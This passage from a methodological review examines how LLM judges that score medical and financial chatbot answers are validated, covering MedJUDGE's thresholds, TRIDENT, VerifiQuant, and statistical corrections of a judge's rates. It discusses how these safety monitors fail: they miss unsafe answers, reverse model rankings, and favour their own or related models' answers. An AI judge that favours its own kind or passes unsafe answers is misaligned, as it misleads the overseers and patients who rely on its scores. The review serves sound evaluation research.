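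Tests for bias were much rarer. The next table gives the number of studies that tested each kind.

| What the researchers tested | Studies |
|---|---|
| Whether the order of answers affects the verdict | 3 |
| Whether the judge favours its own or related models' answers | 2 |
| Whether the judge works across medical specialties | 2 |
| Whether longer answers score higher | 1 |
| Whether scores vary with the patient's race, gender or social status | 1 |
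| Whether the judge treats severe errors as worse than minor ones | 0 |
| Whether scores stay stable over time | 0 |

The zero for severity is the most worrying, because a judge that gives a missing bleeding warning the same weight as a spelling mistake can't measure risk awareness. The count may be slightly too strict, since one of the 49 studies, *FineRadScore*, had a judge score the severity of errors in radiology reports.

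The review's totals for bias are also inconsistent. In the main text, 13 studies tested for bias in some form and 36 did not. A supplementary table describes the same 36 as reporting no attempt to *reduce* bias, which is different from not testing for it, since shuffling the order of answers may reduce a bias without revealing how large it was. The review also reports one study of demographic bias in some places and none in another.

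The larger review, by a different team also led by a Li, covers 134 studies. The team recorded whether each study had compared its judge with expert ratings, but didn't publish how many had or record the number of raters. They plotted the results of studies that reported one of three common measures.

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
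| Percentage agreement | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

At least one study appears in two of these rows, so the table covers at most 35 of the 134. Other studies may have compared a judge with experts using different measures, such as F1. The medians look good, perhaps partly because researchers whose judge agreed poorly with experts were less likely to publish the figure.

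Agreement can also depend heavily on how hard the test is. In one of the studies, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. Testing only the unaltered concepts would have made the judge look reliable.

The rubrics in the 134 studies covered eight kinds of quality, including factuality, completeness and safety. The review doesn't summarize agreement separately for each kind, and its individual results for safety vary widely. One judge's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with experts' scores on part of a psychosocial safety rubric, while another's had a correlation of 0.48 on the safety of counselling responses.

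### What MedJUDGE's thresholds rest on

Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose MedJUDGE to address the gaps they found. It sets requirements for LLM judges, and these requirements become stricter as the risk to patients grows. Low-risk uses include research and teaching. In moderate-risk uses, such as checking summaries of patient records, a person must verify the result before anyone acts on it. High-risk uses could directly affect care.

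| | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Relevant training | Board-certified or equivalent, from several sites | Subspecialists from several institutions |
| Agreement to report | Among experts | Among experts, and between judge and experts | The same, plus validation across institutions |
| Separate panels to develop and validate the judge | Not required | Not required | Required |
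| Limit on the judging system's error rate | 30% | 10% | 5% |

MedJUDGE requires separate panels for designing and approving a judge only in high-risk uses, so in other uses the people who helped design a judge can also approve it. Its requirements for experts don't mention blinding at any level. Evaluators add experts until each new one changes agreement by less than about 0.05. This shows when the agreement figure has settled, but the figure would also settle quickly if all the experts shared a mistaken belief.

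The 30% limit comes from HealthBench, where physicians' agreement with one another, measured by F1 score, ranged from 0.569 to 0.730. The researchers subtracted the highest score from 1 to get a disagreement rate of about 27%, then rounded up. This figure is only rough, because an F1 score is not a percentage of agreement.

The larger problem is that disagreement between two physicians is not the same as an error rate. Suppose each physician gives the wrong yes/no verdict with probability $e$, independently of the other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

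$$2e(1 - e) = 0.27 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.16$$

Under this simple model, a judge that is wrong 30% of the time would make almost twice as many errors as a physician. If the limit is meant to hold judges to the physicians' standard, it should be closer to 16%.

The 10% and 5% limits are stricter versions of the first, and they would be hard to check. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. Even a judge that was always right would differ from one of the two physicians on every such case, so it would differ from each physician on about 11% of all cases on average. Evaluators could show an error rate below 5% only with labels much more reliable than one physician's.

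MedJUDGE also limits how many judges can work in sequence, because each one can add an error. With three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Li and colleagues state that this gets worse if the judges tend to make the same errors, but their own formula gives a lower chance, about 19% for a correlation of 0.6, because errors that fall on the same answers affect fewer answers. The 15% is also doubtful, since they based it on intraclass correlations, which aren't accuracy rates.

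Other thresholds come from outside the medical use of LLMs. Reordering the answers should change scores by less than 5%, a tolerance based partly on quality control in clinical laboratories. The correlation between an answer's length and its score should be below 0.2, the middle of a conventional range for small effects.

MedJUDGE describes all these thresholds as starting points that need testing. It is useful as a list of things to check, particularly severity and demographic bias, but meeting its numerical limits would not show that a judge is safe to use.

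### Three approaches in finance

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,635 requests for unethical help with finance, law or medicine, such as how to recommend a company to clients without disclosing a stake in it. Two LLM judges scored each model's responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers averaged their scores. As a check, expert annotators re-rated each of five models' responses to 25 finance requests. The average difference between the experts' scores and the judges' was 0.0 to 0.3 points, which the researchers call strong agreement.

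Differences in opposite directions can cancel out, as in Kanithi and colleagues' comparison with a clinician. In these four invented ratings, the judges and the expert differ by two points every time.

| Response | Judges' score | Expert's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| D | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The average difference would be 2 if the researchers ignored the signs, but the paper doesn't state which method they used. Even without signs, the judges could have made serious errors and still averaged a difference of 0.3. If they gave a 1 to two of the 25 responses and the expert gave both a 5, with perfect agreement on the rest, the average difference would be 8/25, or 0.32. The judges would have mistaken full compliance for a clear refusal twice. Readers could check for both problems if the researchers published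 the 125 pairs of scores.

The paper doesn't report how many people re-rated the responses or whether they had seen the judges' scores. Annotators for the main dataset needed a degree, relevant coursework and a score of at least 90% on an ethics quiz, which they could retake. They didn't need a professional licence. The researchers kept only requests that three annotators all considered harmful. This makes the dataset cleaner but removes the borderline requests on which judges and experts are most likely to disagree. Refusing to help someone deceive clients is also a different skill from warning the retiree about a leveraged fund.

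*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) uses a much better procedure. The paper describes a system that calculates a financial figure only when the question supports one. The system has a library of 250 formulas, each with a list of required inputs and limits. It should ask for any missing input and decline if no formula fits.

Ko and colleagues first tested VerifiQuant on 80 questions that they had altered so that answering with a plain number would be wrong, for instance by removing an input. Both the alterations and the correct responses came from the library itself. VerifiQuant gave an unjustified number in 10.4% of cases, compared with 27.5% for a rival system with similar checks written into a single prompt.

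This test could favour VerifiQuant, because the answer key came from its own library. So the researchers had another model write 80 new questions without access to the library. Five finance-trained annotators separately decided whether the right response to each question was to answer, ask for missing information, ask for clarification or decline. They didn't know where the questions came from or how any system had responded, and the researchers finalised the majority labels before scoring the systems. The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.84.

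The results on these labels were less favorable to VerifiQuant. The annotators decided that 46 questions did not support a plain numerical answer. VerifiQuant gave one anyway on 4 of them and the rival on 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. VerifiQuant answered only 7 of the 34 questions the annotators considered answerable, mostly because its library had no suitable formula for the others.

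The original answer key also contained mistakes. Two of the altered questions were missing a number for which the library had a sensible default, so VerifiQuant was right to answer them but lost marks for doing so.

The *VerifiQuant* labels meet most of the conditions for independence, but they don't validate an LLM judge because they record what a system should do with a question, not how good an answer is. The annotators also had a clear rule to follow, and they would probably agree less on whether an answer gives the retiree enough warning.

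In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun and colleagues argue more generally that judge scores are diagnostic evidence, which evaluators should anchor on human ratings. If a bank's risk-awareness score suddenly fell, for example, the bank would have good reason to read the latest answers, but it could not conclude that the advice had become unsafe until people who knew the products had rated some of it. *TRIDENT* reports its check in too little detail to provide that anchor. A bank could get one by applying *VerifiQuant*'s procedure to answers instead of questions.

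### What official rules ask for

Li and colleagues summarise three examples of rules and guidance on medical AI. They describe guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as requiring ongoing evaluation of AI that changes after approval, although the FDA calls the contents "recommendations" in the document's title. The EU's AI Act treats medical AI as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight. The World Health Organization warns about hallucination and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily).

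The review describes these documents as covering medical AI in general and mentions no specific requirement to compare an LLM judge with clinicians. In practice, a judge may be hard to separate from the medical AI it evaluates, because a judge that blocks unsafe answers before patients see them is part of the medical system. None of the 49 studies discussed how the FDA would classify their judge.

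In finance, Ko and colleagues write that the major supervisory frameworks don't yet specify how to govern an LLM that produces figures. They cite US bank regulators' model risk guidance, revised in 2026, the Bank of England's 2023 principles for banks, and the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. They designed *VerifiQuant* around requirements these frameworks share, including input checks, a traceable record and a way to hand a case to a person. They don't claim this makes the system compliant, and none of these features shows whether a judge's scores match an expert's.

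### Do experts have to check every evaluation?

There are reasonable arguments against requiring experts every time. Annotation for *TRIDENT* cost more than $18,000, and physicians would charge far more per hour than people with a degree and some coursework. A company that changes its chatbot every week can't wait a month for a panel. Experts also make mistakes and disagree. In MedHELM, a set of medical tests covered by Li and colleagues, the intraclass correlation between clinicians was only 0.43.

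A check doesn't have to cover everything, which weakens the cost argument. The *TRIDENT* annotators made at least six judgments on each of the 2,635 pairs of requests and model responses in the final dataset, so each judgment cost little more than a dollar. At that rate, three people could have independently re-rated all 125 responses in the human check for a few hundred dollars, and publishing their individual scores would have added almost nothing to the cost.

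Evaluators can also reuse expert labels. MedJUDGE recommends keeping a fixed set of cases with known answers and running the judge on them regularly, with an alert if its results shift by more than 5%. A hospital could do this whenever it changes the judge's prompt, and bring experts back when the rubric or the kind of question changes. It should keep some labelled cases away from the people who adjust the judge. Otherwise, they may tune it to those cases, and a good result will no longer show how it performs on new ones.

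Another option is the "silent" trial that Li and colleagues suggest, in which a judge scores real cases while clinicians work as usual without seeing the scores. This produces useful labels only if the clinicians' work already includes a decision about the answer the judge scored, such as whether to correct a draft before sending it to a patient.

A small independent sample can be enough to show that a judge raises far too many false alarms, as Afrasyab's first 120 physician-rated answers did. Showing that a judge catches dangerous answers is harder, because a small sample may contain very few of them.

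## How many human labels are needed, and what can they correct?

A few hundred human labels on randomly chosen answers can correct the overall rate that a judge reports. Finding out how many unsafe answers the judge misses can take thousands, because most answers are safe. In both cases, the labels correct an average and leave the judge's verdicts on individual answers unchanged.

### Correcting the judge's rate

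Suppose a judge scores 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe. With a sensitivity of 0.9, it flags 90 of those. With a specificity of 0.8, it also flags 180 of the 900 acceptable answers. It therefore reports an unsafe rate of 27%, when the true rate is 10%.

If θ is the true rate and *p* is the rate the judge reports, then

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

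Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.27 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 0.10. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe answers equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator.

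Afrasyab's figures show how the correction can fail. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 49.3% of answers under the standard prompt and 24.7% under the new evidence-sufficiency prompt. Its specificity was 0.55 on the third review set and about 0.60 when inferred from the first. Neither set was a random sample of the answers in the main experiment, so the table is only an illustration. The table assumes a sensitivity of 1.00 throughout, taken from the third set.

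| Specificity | Where it comes from | Corrected rate, standard prompt | Corrected rate, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | Third set, lower end of the 95% interval | −21% | −79% |
| 0.55 | Third set, best estimate | 8% | −37% |
| 0.60 | First set | 16% | −26% |
| 0.67 | Third set, upper end of the 95% interval | 24% | −12% |

The rate for the new prompt is negative in every row, so sampling error in the specificity probably doesn't explain it. The judge must have raised fewer false alarms under that prompt, where its specificity was probably at least 0.75. The third set also included answers from the prompt that forced models to give a definite answer. The judge flagged most answers from that prompt, which probably lowered the measured specificity.

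Small changes in specificity can reverse the comparison. If specificity was 0.80 for the new prompt, its corrected unsafe rate would be 6%, slightly better than the standard prompt's 8%. If it was 0.85, the rate would be 11%, which is worse. Other evidence from the study supports an improvement, but these labels can't determine its size. That would take a random sample of physician-rated answers from each prompt.

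### How a correction can keep the wrong ranking

The same problem affects comparisons between models. In this invented example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both models but raises more false alarms about Model A, perhaps because A's answers include doses and urgent symptoms more often.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 10% | 14% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.75 | 0.90 |
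| Rate the judge reports | 31.5% | 21.2% |
| Corrected with one specificity of 0.825 for both | 19.3% | 5.1% |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 10% | 14% |

Model A is safer, but B looks safer on the judge's raw rates. Using one specificity for both models keeps them in the wrong order and widens the gap from 10 points to 14, because the formula subtracts the same number from both rates and then divides both by J.

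*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. A shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

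Correcting each model separately removed the confident mistake, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values. This can help reveal when a shared correction is unreliable, but it won't catch every case. On maths questions, where the models were almost tied, the shared correction wrongly found a clear difference even though the two values of J did not differ significantly.

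### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, add a confidence interval to the correction. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2\, s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\, s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

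where $s_1$ is sensitivity, $s_0$ is specificity, and $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has scored. People have labelled another $m_1$ unsafe answers and $m_0$ acceptable ones. The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's rate, and the other two are the uncertainty in its sensitivity and specificity. The method also adds one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error when estimating each of those rates, so that catching six unsafe answers out of six doesn't count as proof of perfect sensitivity.

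For Afrasyab's standard prompt, this gives a 95% interval from 0% to 36%, even if we assume that the third set's error rates apply. About 90% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity from 60 acceptable answers, so having the judge score another million answers would barely narrow the interval.

The method cuts off any part of an interval below 0%. This is sensible when chance pushes an estimate slightly below zero, but evaluators should still publish a result like −37%, because reporting it as 0% would hide the failed correction and make the chatbot look perfectly safe.

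#### When labels alone do better

Physicians could instead rate a random sample of answers and count the unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when their method gives a more precise estimate than this count from the same number of labels. The table applies their formula to judges with equal sensitivity and specificity, assuming many labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True unsafe rates at which the judge helps |
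|---|---|
| 0.85 | None |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

When unsafe answers are rare, a simple count is already fairly precise, so a judge has to be very accurate to improve on it. If 5% of answers are unsafe, the judge needs both of its accuracy rates to be about 0.96 or higher.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

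The paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The example is too optimistic as a general guide because its corrected rate is exactly zero, so the method cuts off the lower half of the interval. If the same judge had marked 50% of answers as correct instead of 30%, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

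Another approach measures the judge's average error directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a general way to combine a small set of real measurements with many machine predictions. For a judge, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \hat p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(Y_j - \hat Y_j\right)$$

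where $\hat p$ is the share of a large set of answers that the judge flags, and $m$ is the number of answers that people have also labelled. $Y_j$ is 1 if people call answer $j$ unsafe and 0 if they don't, and $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict in the same form. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and adjusts them only as far as the judge is informative:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\hat p - \hat p_m\right)$$

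Here $\bar Y$ is the unsafe rate in the human labels, and $\hat p_m$ is the judge's unsafe rate on the same answers. The formula doesn't use the judge's verdicts when λ is 0, and it is the same as the basic version when λ is 1. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels.

Suppose a judge flags 30% of 2,000 answers. Physicians label a separate random sample of 200 answers and call 20 unsafe. The judge flags 18 of the 20 unsafe answers and 40 of the 180 acceptable ones.

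| Method | Estimated unsafe rate | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 30.0% | ±2.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 11.5% | ±8.8 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 11.0% | ±6.1 |
| Human labels only | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| PPI++ | 10.3% | ±3.8 |

The raw rate has the smallest margin of error, but that margin doesn't include the judge's bias, so the rate is almost certainly wrong. Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the physicians' labels alone. The third, PPI++, is slightly more precise than those labels, using a λ of about 0.27.

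The order of the corrections fits the theory. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that even basic prediction-powered inference has lower variance in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity correction. The proof requires the labelled answers to be a random subset of the answers under evaluation. The judge's verdicts must also be independent of the labelled data, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out, so evaluators shouldn't use the same labels to improve the judge's prompt.

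The advantage of the older correction is that it still works if the share of unsafe answers changes after people have labelled the sample. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested it under such shifts and found an average bias below 0.7 points, while a method that learned to convert the judge's scores into human ones was off by up to 14 points. But the older correction needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and they differed between models in Fiedler's study. A hospital that has replaced its chatbot should therefore label a new random sample instead of reusing last year's.

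Both approaches can handle rubrics with more than two levels. Prediction-powered inference can correct an average score directly. The older correction needs the probability of each possible mistake, such as scoring a 2 as a 4, and a five-level rubric has 20 of these error rates to estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest merging levels that people rarely use. They also assume that each answer has one agreed human label, so when experts disagree, the correction depends on how the evaluators settled the disagreement.

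### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This holds for any unbiased correction, however many answers the judge scores. The theorem covers yes/no labels on randomly chosen answers and treats the judge as a black box.

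Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. Someone who marked every answer as right would agree with the truth 90% of the time but identify none of the errors. A judge that also agrees with the truth on 90 answers can catch some of the ten errors, but it must wrongly reject a right answer for each one it catches, so half of its flags are false alarms. People therefore still have to label many answers to find out how many of the flagged errors are real.

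The exact saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. At best, each human label is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without the judge. If the judge catches all ten errors and also rejects ten right answers, ρ² is 0.44, so 100 labels are worth 180. The theorem shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under these conditions, which limits the value of 100 labels to 200.

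The saving in labels can be much smaller in practice. In Afrasyab's first review set, GPT-5.4-nano caught every unsafe answer but also flagged about 45 acceptable ones. These figures imply a ρ² of about 0.09, so 120 physician labels combined with the judge would give about the same precision as 132 physician labels alone. Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped, but not enough to raise the saving above half for the strongest models.

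A better judge can save more human labels. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the theoretical limit rises from doubling the effective number of labels to quadrupling it. This could happen when checking is much easier than answering, such as when the judge has a physician's list of required warnings. It is less likely when the judge has to notice a missing warning without help.

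### How many answers should people label?

To estimate a specificity near 0.90 to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, evaluators need about

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.90 \times 0.10}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

acceptable answers. This is easy to achieve, because most answers are acceptable. A sample of 150 random answers would usually be enough if 5% were unsafe.

Estimating a sensitivity near 0.90 to the same precision takes 138 *unsafe* answers, and people have to label many others to find them.

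| Share of answers that are unsafe | Random answers to label, within 5 points | Random answers to label, within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 690 | 170 |
| 5% | 2,770 | 690 |
| 1% | 13,800 | 3,500 |

These figures assume that the answers are independent. Ten answers to the same question about warfarin provide less information than one answer to each of ten different questions, so evaluators who reuse questions need more labels. If three physicians rate each answer, the number of ratings triples.

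A hospital may only need to know that the judge's sensitivity is above some minimum. If the judge catches all 29 unsafe answers in a sample, the hospital can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is above 0.90. At a 5% unsafe rate, the hospital would have to label about 580 answers to find 29 unsafe ones. If the judge missed one, the hospital would need a larger sample to support the same claim.

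Evaluators can find unsafe answers faster by choosing questions and prompts that tend to produce them. Afrasyab did this for the third review set, but only 9.1% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 6.7% in the first set. The approach can also distort specificity, since a judge may raise more false alarms on difficult questions. It is safer to measure specificity on a random sample and use the selected answers to look for unsafe answers the judge misses.

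No published finance study seems to report how a judge of risk warnings performs, in sensitivity and specificity, against finance professionals' labels. A bank would therefore have to guess both rates when planning its first sample, then adjust the sample size after labelling a small batch.

### Why people must also check answers the judge passed

If experts label only the flagged answers, where most of the unsafe ones should be, their labels show how many of the flags are right but not how many unsafe answers the judge missed. With no misses on record, the judge would appear to have perfect sensitivity.

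Checking a few of the passed answers solves the problem only if the calculation accounts for how few were checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example from cancer screening, where the scan corresponds to the judge and the biopsy to the physician's label.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients with this result |
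|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 58%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so each cancer found in that group represents about ten. After weighting, sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%. The weighting assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of others with the same scan result.

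Evaluators can make that assumption safe by choosing passed answers at random and recording what fraction they chose. If they find few misses, though, one more or one fewer will still change the estimate considerably. With four cancers instead of five among the 40 normal scans, the estimated sensitivity would be 63%, and with six it would be 53%. In the study's simulations, the usual statistical corrections were inadequate when misses were this rare.

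Physicians should also label flagged and unflagged answers in the same way. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better test to check positive results than to check negative ones exaggerates both sensitivity and specificity. An evaluation would have this flaw if physicians checked the flagged answers and another LLM checked the rest.

### Judges that abstain

A judge could also decide only the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) tries one judge, passes uncertain cases to another, and guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people on the verdicts it keeps. It deals with preferences between two answers. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply a similar idea to factual correctness:

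1. The judge gives a verdict and an uncertainty score.
2. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the judge searches the web and tries again.
3. If the uncertainty is above a second threshold after the search, the judge abstains.

The researchers set the thresholds using answers whose correctness they already know. They choose a maximum error rate for accepted verdicts, then keep as many verdicts as they can while the upper confidence limit on the error rate stays below that maximum. This guarantee on the error rate requires the labelled answers to come from the same distribution as the new ones, so a new chatbot or a different kind of question can invalidate it.

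The number of labels needed depends on how strict the guarantee is. If evaluators fix the thresholds in advance, 59 accepted verdicts with no errors are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. With one error, they need 93. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 accepted verdicts with no errors. People would have to label more answers than this, because the judge abstains on some of them.

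Badshah and colleagues tested their method on short factual questions, using reference answers instead of expert ratings. Their proof applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the standard version of the method searches many pairs of thresholds for the best one. They provide a more conservative version that accounts for this search. They did not test having humans review the cases where the judge abstained.

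A judge can meet the guarantee and still pass every unsafe answer. If 4% of answers are unsafe, a judge that confidently passes every answer is wrong only 4% of the time, which is within a 5% limit. A hospital would need to limit the share of *unsafe* answers that the judge passes, which requires labelled unsafe answers. To show that this share is below 5%, it would need 59 unsafe answers, none of which the judge passed. If 5% of answers are unsafe, finding that many would mean labelling about 1,180 random answers.

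Dorner and colleagues warn that a judge's abstentions can also distort comparisons between models if they are related to how well a model performs. If a judge abstains mostly on one model's worst answers, that model will look better than it is, unless people rate those answers and include them in the total.

Some methods need no labels, but they don't guarantee an error rate. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) ranks a panel's verdicts by risk, using signs such as disagreement between judges and verdicts that change when the answers appear in a different order. On a benchmark of hallucinations, the panel was wrong on 19.4% of all items but only 7.9% of the half ranked least risky. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding which answers people should read first. Calculating the 7.9% required the benchmark's correct labels, so a hospital using the same ranking would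 have to label a random sample of its own low-risk half to find the error rate there.
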